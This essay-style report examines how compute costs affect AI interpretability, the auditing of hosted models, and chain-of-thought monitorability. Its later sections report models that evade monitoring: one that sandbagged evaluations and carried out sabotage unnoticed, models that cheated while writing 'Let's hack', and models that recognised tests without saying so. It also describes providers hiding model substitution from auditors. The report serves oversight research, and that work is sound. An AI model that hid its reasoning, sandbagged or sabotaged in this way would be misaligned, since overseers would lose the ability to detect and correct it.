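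Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same pattern in 12 real language models. They trained simple classifiers to recognise a concept, such as a part of speech or a piece of LaTeX code, from only a few neurons. If one neuron is enough to recognise a concept, it is close to a dedicated detector. Across 58 concepts, single neurons in experts often did almost as well as larger groups, while single neurons in dense models did much worse. OLMoE, which uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters per token, had neurons closer to dedicated detectors than a dense seven-billion-parameter model from the same family. Sparser routing also helped. Mixtral 8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6 per cent.

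However, the comparison favours experts in two ways. Herbst and colleagues took the best result from any layer and any expert, so a model with 64 experts per layer had 64 chances in each layer, while a dense model had one. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so some of the sorting was already done. An analyst who doesn't know in advance which expert to look at has a harder job.

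Their second experiment avoids part of this problem by explaining whole experts. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each of several hundred experts, and another used the descriptions to predict which texts would activate them. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For 30 experts, the researchers then had new sentences written to match the descriptions. In most cases the matching expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word, and in 80 per cent of cases the router didn't use it at all for sentences meant for other experts. Many experts had narrow functions, such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

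Other studies are less encouraging. *RouterInterp* (2026), which explains routing with autoencoder features, finds that experts often respond to several unrelated small topics, so an accurate description of an expert is a list of topics joined by "or". Such a list can still predict an expert's activity well, so Herbst and colleagues' high scores don't rule out such mixtures. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) offers a reason for the mixtures. The router multiplies a token's internal vector by a matrix, so tokens with similar vectors go to similar experts. To understand the experts, an analyst has to understand how the model arranges those vectors, and nobody fully understands that in dense models either.

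Designers can make routing easier to interpret. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes a router that compares tokens and experts by their direction in a low-dimensional space, so an analyst can read an expert's speciality from its position. About 15 per cent of the experts, which are very small, specialised in a single category such as time or geography. In a companion paper, five different routing structures gave about the same quality, so a more readable router may sacrifice very little quality.

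The evidence so far suggests that using experts to reduce computation doesn't make a model harder to interpret and may make it easier, but the evidence doesn't yet cover the largest models. DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 3 per cent of its experts for each token, so if the trend in Herbst and colleagues' data continues, its neurons should be easier to interpret than any they tested. They expected this but lacked the memory and computing power to check.

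### Compressed attention and recurrent layers

In full attention, the model computes a score for every earlier token, so an analyst can see which tokens a layer drew on. DeepSeek-V3's compressed attention keeps one entry per token, so these scores are still available. DeepSeek-V4 merges up to 128 tokens into one entry, so a high score may identify a passage instead of a word. V4's learned index also produces a readable list of the entries it selected, from which an analyst can see what the layer left out. No published study seems to have measured how much analysts lose from the merging.

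Recurrent layers have no attention scores because they fold every token into a state of fixed size. *LaTIM* (2025) rewrites the computation of each layer in Mamba, a well-known recurrent design, as contributions from individual tokens, so that analysts can apply techniques made for attention. Some other tools needed less work. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) cites earlier research that applied the "tuned lens", which reads provisional predictions from the middle of a model, to Mamba. Tools that read the vectors passing between layers therefore seem to carry over better than tools that read attention.

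Researchers have to rebuild a tool only once for each design, so the extra work is modest if a design lasts. But hybrid designs have spread quickly since 2024, and they mix layers in different ways. In Kimi K3, attention scores exist in only one of every four layers that combine information from different tokens. Rapid change in architectures could slow analysts more than any single design does, and cost pressure is one cause of that change.

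### Low precision and distillation

Quantization doesn't change a model's structure, so the same interpretability tools still run. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) compares 4-bit and 8-bit copies of several open models with the 16-bit originals. The number of dead neurons (those that never activate) hardly changed, but the effect on redundancy among neurons varied by model. These results are reassuring but limited, so an analyst who finds the neurons behind some behaviour in the 16-bit version should still confirm the finding in the copy that customers use.

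Distillation raises a bigger concern, because the smaller student model has fewer neurons for the concepts it learns. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) studied this under controlled conditions in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a small model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer to be active at once, which forced the neurons to specialise. When they then trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate one of these layers, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the original ones.

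The loss of interpretability may be smaller in practice, because ordinary distillation copies a model's outputs rather than a single layer, and the teacher's neurons usually respond to a mix of features already. A small student is also cheaper to study. But an analyst can't assume that an explanation of the teacher applies to the student, since the two can compute the same answer in different ways.

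### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

The cheap designs described so far weren't built to be interpreted. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI accepted a very high compute cost to get models that people can trace by hand. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be exactly zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in every matrix, and they gradually kept fewer until about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections. A mixture of experts isn't sparse in this sense, because almost all the weights inside an expert are non-zero.

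The team measured the benefit on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without losing accuracy, by fixing parts of it at their average activity. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another separates single from double, and an attention head copies the result to the end of the text.

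The analysis of nested lists in Python is stronger evidence of understanding than a circuit diagram alone, because it predicted a failure nobody had seen. From the circuit, the model appeared to compute how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the brackets over the whole text. A very long list should therefore dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability.

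Gao and colleagues estimate that their weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of equal capability. Part of this difference comes from the hardware, and is a severe case of Hooker's hardware lottery. On Nvidia's H100, the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the general-purpose units perform only about 60 trillion. Weight-sparse models can't make good use of the faster units because scattered zeros break up the blocks. Gao and colleagues argue that even purpose-built chips couldn't close the gap, because the wiring needed to connect any weight to any calculation takes up space.

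OpenAI's *understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* reports that larger sparse models can be both more capable and more interpretable than smaller ones. But the team struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters, and a review published a year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still describes this as a challenge. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to match the capability of frontier models. They suggest building a series of sparse models, up to the capability of GPT-3 (2020), and looking for the same circuits in ordinary, dense models. They also trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with "bridges" that translate between the two, so that an analyst can find a circuit in the sparse model and test it in the dense one.

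Later work partly supports the main claim. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that analysts can explain a substantial fraction of a sparse model's remaining weights one at a time, which they can't do in dense models. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication with simple English sentences, also found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks and a weaker effect on the third.

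However, the replication shows that the method for extracting circuits can produce convincing circuits that the full model doesn't use. One test used a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The method still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. In another test, the full model chose the right pronoun in 81 per cent of sentences with two names of the same gender, while many of the extracted circuits almost always chose the wrong one. The replication set the removed parts to zero instead of their average, which may have made these failures worse. This flaw in the extraction method doesn't show that sparse training fails, but it makes the 16-fold figure a weaker measure of how much better people understand these models.

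### Localised architectures

Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, argue that AI models are opaque partly because of the hardware. Models that are easy to interpret, such as decision trees, do not combine many inputs at once. Clusters of graphics processors move data so quickly that designers can connect almost every part of a model to every other part. If communication were slow and each node could do more, Seet and colleagues argue, designers would have to keep computation local, and analysts could more easily assign a function to each part.

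Seet and colleagues argue by analogy and report no experiments of their own. They cite a training method that penalises connections between neurons, which produced more modular networks with slightly worse performance, but only on small tasks. They also survey possible hardware. Analogue electronics already exist, but they see little reason for models on them to be more local than models on today's chips. The option they rate best on energy and expressiveness, logic built from moving molecules, is still speculative.

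Export controls provided a rough test of whether slow links between chips lead to local computation within a model. DeepSeek adapted its training and routing to the H800's slower links, but each expert remained an ordinary dense network. Slower links evidently don't have to have that effect, at least when they are only about half as fast.

Seet and colleagues doubt that companies would give up performance for interpretability alone, but suggest that taxes on energy-hungry data centres could make localised hardware profitable if it used less power. A tax like Virginia's would be far too small to do this. A larger one would reward any efficient hardware, whether or not people could interpret the models on it.

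### The interpretability premium

The interpretability premium is the extra compute that a more interpretable design needs to match the capability of a less interpretable one. If the interpretable design takes m times the compute, and the ordinary one costs C, then:

Extra cost = (m − 1) × C

For weight-sparse models, m is between 100 and 1,000. Later designs have a lower m, although they make different things readable. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) force the input to each feed-forward layer to be a combination of a few features from a very large set. Storing so many features would take too much memory, so the model computes each one from its index when needed. They estimate that, at 1.3 billion parameters, training this model costs 8 to 14 times as much as training an equally capable dense model. In their main comparison,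 their model needed 20 billion tokens of text to reach about the same loss as the dense model reached after 3 billion, so extra text accounts for a factor of nearly seven. On several tests, including steering the model's output, the features did at least as well as those that a sparse autoencoder finds in a dense model.

The lowest estimate of the penalty for making a model interpretable comes from the company Guide Labs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) insert a layer between a language model's main body and its output, so that every prediction is an exact sum of contributions from labelled concepts and an unlabelled remainder. They report that the penalty is small and doesn't grow with scale. Their 8-billion-parameter model comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to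 16 times as much compute.

This is a developer's claim about its own product, and other groups should test it. The design also explains less than a weight-sparse model does. It shows which of some 33,000 concepts contributed to a word, but the layers that produced those concepts are still an ordinary transformer. The company also had to label over a trillion tokens of text with concepts, which itself takes computation. The extra computation needed for interpretability therefore depends on what someone wants to know about the model. Tracing individual connections still requires an extremely large amount, while naming the concepts behind an output may require fairly little.

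Take a hypothetical model that costs $10 million to train with an ordinary design:

| m | Extra cost now | With a 50% tax on all compute | If compute became 90% cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $1 million | $1.5 million | $0.1 million |
| 10 | $90 million | $135 million | $9 million |
| 100 | $990 million | $1,485 million | $99 million |
| 1,000 | $9,990 million | $14,985 million | $999 million |

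Cheaper compute lowers the sum in each row and a uniform tax raises it, but neither changes m. Suppose a bank expects an interpretable model to save it $100 million in errors and legal costs. If m is 10, the bank would pay the premium without the tax but not with it.

### Does cheap compute favour opaque models?

Some people blame cheap computation for opaque AI. Seet and colleagues, for example, argue that powerful parallel chips let developers train huge networks on raw data, and that the industry moved away from more readable methods. Others hope that cheap computation will make interpretability more affordable. The formula supports each view for a different kind of developer.

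A company that competes to have the most capable model will usually spend its whole budget whatever compute costs. With m at 10, an interpretable design gives it the capability of an ordinary model trained on a tenth of that budget. The reducible loss rises by about half, as in the earlier case of a run cut from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Only a lower m makes interpretability more attractive to this company, because when compute prices fall, rivals with ordinary designs can increase their compute by just as much.

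A buyer who needs only a fixed level of quality, however, has no reason to spend the savings from lower prices on a larger model. If a hospital wants a model that is good enough to sort letters, a tenfold fall in prices cuts the premium it pays to a tenth. There may be many such buyers, since most of the tokens on OpenRouter come from models below the frontier. But customers who choose cheap models also care about cost, and a tenfold premium on running costs would raise a price of 50 cents per million tokens to $5.

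The case for cheap compute is strongest in research. Each experiment needs a fixed amount of compute, so lower prices let researchers run more experiments or larger ones. DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes on a machine with eight 80-gigabyte chips, and memory was one reason Herbst and colleagues left the model out. Gao and colleagues' proposal to reach GPT-3's level would cost far more. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 describes 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Using 100 to 1,000 times that much compute would cost roughly $50 million to $500 million at DeepSeek-V3's cost per FLOP. Few groups outside the largest companies could pay for it, and a 50 per cent tax would add $25 million to $250 million.

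Training thresholds also work against interpretable designs, because they count operations rather than capability. If an interpretable design needs ten times the compute, its developer could cross the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP line with a model about as capable as an ordinary one trained on 10²⁴. A hard cap would be worse, because it would limit the capability of interpretable models more strictly than that of opaque ones. The EU's exemption for exploratory research covers experiments but not products. Legislators could avoid most of this by giving tax credits or higher limits to designs that pass an interpretability test, although Gao and colleagues admit that their own measure, circuit size, doesn't fully capture what people mean by interpretability.

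Higher compute prices could therefore make the industry either more or less opaque overall. They would slow the growth of large dense models, but also take money from research that might explain those models. If Guide Labs' low estimate of the premium holds up, compute prices will matter much less for its kind of explanation, and customers' demand for explanations will matter more.

### Which model did the auditor test?

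People usually reach commercial models through an API, an interface that takes a prompt and returns text. Behind the API, providers can save money by sending easy questions to a smaller model, running a quantised copy, or replacing the model without changing its name. These practices can be legitimate, but a test result applies only to the model that produced it.

Routing can mislead an auditor even when the provider is honest. A router that sends hard questions to the best model will also send it many of an evaluator's questions, because evaluators tend to write hard ones. The evaluation then measures the best model, while most customers with everyday questions get a cheaper one. Unannounced updates cause a similar problem over time, since a result from March may not apply to the model offered under the same name in June.

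Dishonest providers can save more by secretly substituting cheaper models. The cheapest models in Willison's price lists cost an eightieth as much per output token as the most expensive. If costs are proportional to prices, a provider that used the cheapest model in place of the most expensive for a tenth of its output would cut its costs by almost 10 per cent, and no single answer would look suspicious.

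*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines this practice, which it calls model substitution, and several ways to hide it. A provider could use a quantised copy, mix answers from two models at random, or recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the advertised model. The paper compares detection methods, from asking the model its name to checking the probabilities it assigns to words. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that methods based only on output or style often fail against realistic substitution, and that many stronger methods assume access that outsiders don't have. It tries to identify closed models from the reasoning summaries that some services display.

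Auditors can do more when the advertised model is openly released, because they can run their own copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each API response among responses from the auditor's copy. If the API uses the same model, every rank should be equally common. The test is meant to work without specially constructed queries, which a dishonest provider could recognise and send to the advertised model.

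*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for partial substitution that accounts for legitimate differences that can look like it. A provider may use a different temperature, which controls how random the output is, or add its own system prompt. These settings make all the responses somewhat more or less likely under the auditor's copy of the model. A substitute model instead produces particular responses that remain unlikely for the advertised model at any temperature. The test scores how unlikely each response is and looks for these outliers.

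When a different model wrote 10 per cent of the responses, the API-TAIL test detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. On 26 honest services, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9 per cent of the time. Other tests, set to tolerate the same honest variations, had no power to detect a 10 per cent substitution from 200 requests.

These rates are good enough to choose services for closer investigation, but not to prove fraud. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 services replace a tenth of their responses. At a detection rate of 69 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 6.9 per cent, the test would flag about 35 of them and about 66 honest services, so about two-thirds of the flagged services would be honest. A second test would help only if an honest service's unusual settings didn't trigger the same false alarm.

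Mixtures of experts make this kind of audit harder to carry out. V4-Pro uses an eighth as many parameters per token as Llama 3.1 405B, which is a great advantage for a busy provider. But an auditor who sends 200 requests mostly pays to hold the model in memory. At one byte per parameter, V4-Pro needs at least twenty 80-gigabyte chips and Llama needs six. At $2 per chip-hour, twenty chips cost $40 an hour. A regulator could easily afford that, but a volunteer or a small university group may find it awkward to arrange the machines.

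### What EU evaluators can require

For closed models, regulators can use the law to obtain the reference copy that outsiders lack. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or when the provider's documents aren't enough to judge whether the provider complies. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers that refuse, by up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

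An API alone would leave the Commission's experts with most of the difficulties that other auditors face. With access to the parameters, they could study a closed model's internals and run tests like API-TAIL, comparing the official version with what customers receive. Article 92 doesn't mention parameters by name, so a provider might dispute a request for them, although "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to include them. The experts would also need records of which version answered each request and when the provider changed it. A hospital or newspaper checking a closed model has no right to any of this under Article 92 and must still rely on the public interface.

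## Does cost pressure work against readable reasoning?

An auditor who can't interpret a model's internal numbers can still read its chain of thought, if the model writes one and the provider shares it. The text helps people notice misbehaviour, but producing it takes computation, and most ways of saving computation leave less to read. There is some evidence that these savings make models harder to monitor, but much less that cost explains why OpenAI's models became harder to monitor in 2026.

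### What a chain of thought costs

Each token of a chain of thought takes another pass through the model. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) gives a formula for the computation in one pass:

FLOP per generated token = 2 × active parameters + 4 × layers × attention width × earlier tokens

The first term is the familiar rule of thumb. The second is the computation for consulting earlier tokens, which this formula counts at twice the rate that Kaplan and colleagues used. If the earlier example model, with 10 billion parameters, has 40 layers and an attention width of 4,096, the second term adds about 3 per cent to the first after 1,000 tokens and equals it after roughly 30,000. A chain of 30,000 tokens therefore takes about 14 times as much computation as one of 3,000.

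Customers pay for these tokens too. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $40 per million tokens, 5,000 tokens of reasoning cost 20 cents per question, or $2 million for ten million questions. Customers also have to wait 50 seconds for those 5,000 tokens if the model generates 100 per second.

Another model usually has to read the text, because there is so much of it. A monitor of the same size needs about as many FLOP to read a chain of thought as the first model needed to write it, but it uses its chips more efficiently because it can process the whole text in parallel. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the company monitors all external use in which the model operates tools, at "significant compute cost".

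### Why people want to read it

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, argues that written reasoning offers a useful but fragile way to oversee AI. Within one pass through a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the number of layers limits how many steps the model can take in sequence. To take more, it has to write a token and run again with that token as input. The paper argues that a sufficiently hard task therefore forces the model to write out some of its reasoning, which people can usually understand because the model learned from human writing.

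Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud. Models also have a propensity to do so, often writing out their reasoning even when they don't need to. In both cases the text can reveal a plan before the model acts on it. Models that cheat on a task have written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened when OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 (quoted in Kahn 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*).

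The opportunity to monitor a model's reasoning is fragile because it depends on how developers build and train the model. More reinforcement learning could make the written reasoning drift away from ordinary English, and grading the reasoning could teach a model to write what graders like. A new architecture could let a model take more reasoning steps without writing them down. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that some harmful actions need little reasoning and may leave no trace in the text.

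Cost pressure will probably reduce the reasoning that a model writes out of habit before it reduces the reasoning that the model needs to write out for hard tasks. A company that pays for every token has reason to remove text that doesn't improve the answer, including much of the habitual reasoning. It has less reason to remove text that the model needs, unless it finds another way to do the same work.

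### Penalties on length

The most direct way to save tokens is to reward short chains during training. A developer who wanted the penalty to match the real cost would use something like:

Reward = value of the answer − price per token × tokens written

Suppose a correct answer is worth $1, a wrong one nothing, and tokens cost $40 per million. Another 1,000 tokens cost 4 cents, so they are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by at least 4 percentage points. A 50 per cent tax raises that threshold to 6 points. Even a uniform tax on all compute would therefore shorten chains of thought, although it wouldn't change the best model size at fixed usage. The reward doesn't include any benefit the extra text has for a monitor.

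Korbak and colleagues warned that a length penalty might lead a model to skip important reasoning steps. In the closest test, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) studied three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one through compression of its chain of thought, one through training against a monitor, and one through training on synthetic documents. They then added a stage of training that rewarded chains of thought for being informative about the model's own output, and monitorability improved in all three.

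This supports the warning, since compression did make one model harder to monitor. It also suggests the damage is partly reversible. But Bakker and Anwar chose these models to test a repair, so the result doesn't show how much harm a mild commercial length penalty would do.

Shorter reasoning may also be easier for a model to manipulate. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study in which researchers told models to follow rules in their reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without the word "chromosome". Success rates ranged from 0.1 to 36.1 per cent across more than 13 models, and fell as the reasoning got longer. If being able to follow such rules helps a model hide its plans, shortening its reasoning would make hiding them easier.

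OpenAI accidentally graded chains of thought during reinforcement learning and concluded that this probably had no substantial effect on monitorability. The reviewer in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* writes that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of his additional concern. The incident involved grading rather than a length penalty, but it is a reason not to assume that all pressure on chains of thought makes them harder to monitor.

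A provider can also save tokens without retraining by stopping the reasoning once the model seems ready to answer. The provider has to check repeatedly whether the model is ready, and in the early-stopping paper these checks added computation equal to 43 to 83 per cent of the FLOP in the original chain. Stopping early therefore saves computation only when it removes more than the checks add.

### A larger model that writes less

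A larger model can often solve a problem in fewer written steps. According to a second-hand summary in the business magazine Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that a relatively small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger one with a short chain. The smaller model is easier to monitor but takes more compute to run, though the size of the difference would vary by task.

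Suppose a model with 10 billion parameters needs 5,000 tokens to answer a question, and one with 30 billion needs only 1,000. By the simple rule, the smaller model uses 10¹⁴ FLOP and the larger one 6 × 10¹³, so the smaller model's more readable answer takes two-thirds more computation.

But the larger model takes more compute to train. If both models train on one trillion tokens, the larger one needs an extra 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. It saves 4 × 10¹³ FLOP on each question, so it uses less compute overall only after three billion questions. By then the smaller model would have written 15 trillion tokens. For comparison, all the models on OpenRouter processed 9.9 trillion tokens a week in February 2026. A popular chatbot might easily answer that many questions, but a specialised model might never do so.

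| Tax | Questions before the larger model is cheaper |
|---|---|
| None, or 50% on all compute | 3.0 billion |
| 50% on inference only | 2.0 billion |
| 50% on training only | 4.5 billion |

Taxing inference favours a larger model that writes less reasoning, while taxing training favours a smaller model that writes more. This assumes the two models are of equal quality and counts only FLOP. Customers who dislike waiting would prefer the larger model before FLOP alone favoured it, provided it generates tokens at a similar speed.

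### Replacing text with internal steps

A model that uses latent reasoning does part of its reasoning without writing it down. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version called Coconut. An ordinary language model turns the result of each pass into a word, which becomes its next input. Coconut uses the final internal vector as the next input instead. After a set number of these "continuous thoughts", the model writes its answer in text.

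Hao and colleagues taught this gradually, starting with normal written reasoning and replacing it with latent thoughts one step at a time, from the first step onward. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, a model based on GPT-2 got 34.1 per cent right with latent reasoning, 42.9 per cent with written reasoning and 16.5 per cent with neither. With latent reasoning, it averaged 8.2 tokens per problem instead of 25, including six latent thoughts, each of which takes a full pass. This cut the number of passes by two-thirds and removed all the readable reasoning.

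Coconut did better on a logic task that requires planning, scoring 97 per cent against 77.5 per cent for written reasoning. However, a version with the same gradual training but no latent thoughts scored 95.5 per cent, so most of that gain seems to have come from the training method. Gradual training also mattered on GSM8k, where Coconut scored only 14.4 per cent without it. This form of latent reasoning still depended on written reasoning as training material.

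The model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) repeats some of its layers instead. Two layers process the input, a block of four can be repeated, and two more produce the next token. The block starts from a random state and receives the input again on each repetition, which keeps the process stable. With 32 repetitions, the eight layers act like 132. By Korbak and colleagues' argument, such a model has much less need to write out its reasoning, because it can take many more steps in sequence before each token.

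Geiping and colleagues' model has 3.5 billion parameters, 1.5 billion of them in a block that it runs repeatedly. With 32 repetitions, it does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters. On GSM8k, with worked examples in the prompt, it solved 42 per cent of the problems with 32 repetitions and none with one. OLMo-2-1124-7B, an ordinary model, solved 66 per cent with about a seventh of the FLOP per token. Geiping and colleagues had less training text and only one full-scale run, so a better-trained looped model would probably narrow the gap.

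### Results from 2026

Newer looped models have closed much of the gap in ability with written reasoning. In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters roughly matched the accuracy of written reasoning and finished its reasoning phase 2.5 to 6.9 times faster. But the saving in time can be much larger than the saving in cost. In *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026), refining several latent thoughts together instead of one after another shortens the reasoning phase about 42-fold but raises total throughput by only 9.2 per cent. If a provider's cost depends on chip time, that makes each answer about 8 per cent cheaper.

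Some looped models use more computation than the ordinary models they outperform. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) tests Ouro-2.6B, which passes each token through its layers four times. Ouro needs 2.63 times as many FLOP per token as Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model with more parameters, so it would use less computation on the same problem only if it wrote fewer than 38 per cent as many tokens. Ouro solved 26.7 per cent of the problems from a difficult mathematics competition, while Qwen3-4B solved 3.3 per cent.

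The case for looping is stronger when texts are long. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out that both written reasoning and Coconut's latent thoughts lengthen the context, while repeating layers does not. A looped model therefore avoids part of the second term in the cost formula and needs less memory for the KV cache.

Loops also seem limited in how much text they can replace. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) shows that, in theory, a model with L loops needs to write down only every L-th step, so with ten loops a reader would miss nine steps in ten. But ordinary training teaches a model only to predict the written tokens, which makes the unwritten steps harder to learn as L grows. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) found little benefit beyond two loops in a programming model. It also found that combining written and latent reasoning improved results by more than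 the sum of their separate gains. A developer who wants the most capable model therefore has a reason to keep some written reasoning, even if loops are cheap to run.

### GPT-6 Astra

Latent reasoning has apparently reached a widely used product. Kahn reports that OpenAI used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra, a design that The Information first described. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited their use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Several safety experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

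Kahn presents efficiency as the attraction of looped models. He writes that they have matched standard models with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power, but he doesn't name the studies, and Ouro's higher cost per token shows that the saving isn't automatic. He also mentions another possible motive, which is that hidden reasoning makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on Astra's output.

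OpenAI confirms in its safety overview that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI adds that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The overview doesn't attribute the drop in monitorability to cost.

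Shorter text doesn't fully explain the drop in monitorability either. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that monitorability was lower "across most output token lengths". If Astra had merely written less, comparisons at the same length should have shown little difference. Looping could cause this pattern, because the model would do more hidden computation per written token, but so could changes in training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

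In November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, which measures monitorability indirectly by testing how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how well it can control its chain of thought. Better base models and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase control. Pachocki and colleagues expect monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent. Inc. Russia's account of the study includes the wish to save compute among the causes, but the study's own summary doesn't mention cost.

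The finding on reinforcement learning is hard to reconcile with research OpenAI published eight months earlier. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* called this lack of control reassuring, and The Decoder reports that one kind of reinforcement learning reduced control more than tenfold in the accompanying study. The effect may depend on the type of training. The decline in monitorability has continued since GPT-6 Astra, at least in part. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

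### Does the text show the real reasoning?

Paying for written reasoning makes less sense if the text doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 test in which Anthropic's researchers gave models hints to the answers. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava replied in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures.

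A model's written reasoning can also omit information found in its internal states. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that Anthropic translated Claude Opus 4.6's internal states into text and found signs that the model recognised it was in a test. These signs appeared more than 5 per cent of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, but the written reasoning rarely mentioned the suspicion.

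More text can even make a monitor worse. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, the monitor, GPT-6.2 Astra, missed 19 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51 per cent when it also read the full chain of thought. Exame notes that OpenAI gave neither the number of records nor an explanation, and that other research has found cases where reading the reasoning helped. A persuasive justification may have misled the monitor, which comes from the same family of models.

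These results weaken the case for readable reasoning but don't remove it. Korbak and colleagues claimed only that reading the text could catch some misbehaviour that other methods miss, not that the text was complete. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether a person can follow the text and whether the text contains all the reasoning needed for the answer. It leaves to other tests whether the model really reasoned that way, a separate question that the word "faithful" tends to blur with the first two. Cutting tokens most directly threatens completeness, but making the text longer wouldn't by itself make it an accurate record of the model's reasoning.

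### Which price changes favour readable reasoning?

The table gives the likely direction of each effect for three designs of equal quality. The directions are inferences from the costs above, since no published experiment appears to have varied the price of compute and measured the effect on monitorability.

| Change | Small model, long written reasoning | Larger model, short written reasoning | Looped model, little written reasoning |
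|---|---|---|---|
| Inference FLOP cost more | Discouraged | Favoured | Depends on the number of loops |
| Training FLOP cost more | Favoured | Discouraged | Discouraged |
| Memory or links between chips become scarcer | Mixed | Discouraged | Favoured |
| Flat tax on written tokens | Discouraged | Favoured | Favoured |
| Customers pay more for speed | Discouraged | Favoured | Favoured |

Regulatory thresholds on training compute would discourage looping much as expensive training does. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training their looped model took nearly as many FLOP as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. That comes to about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP for 800 billion tokens, which is above the EU's lower threshold of 10²³. An ordinary model with the same 3.5 billion parameters as theirs would have used 1.7 × 10²² FLOP.

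Chip controls could instead make looped models more attractive if they restrict memory or the links between chips but not arithmetic, as the H800's limits mostly did. Geiping and colleagues note that looped models do more arithmetic per parameter and so need less communication between chips, which helps when links are slow. DeepSeek responded to the H800's limits in other ways, so this remains a possibility rather than an observed effect.

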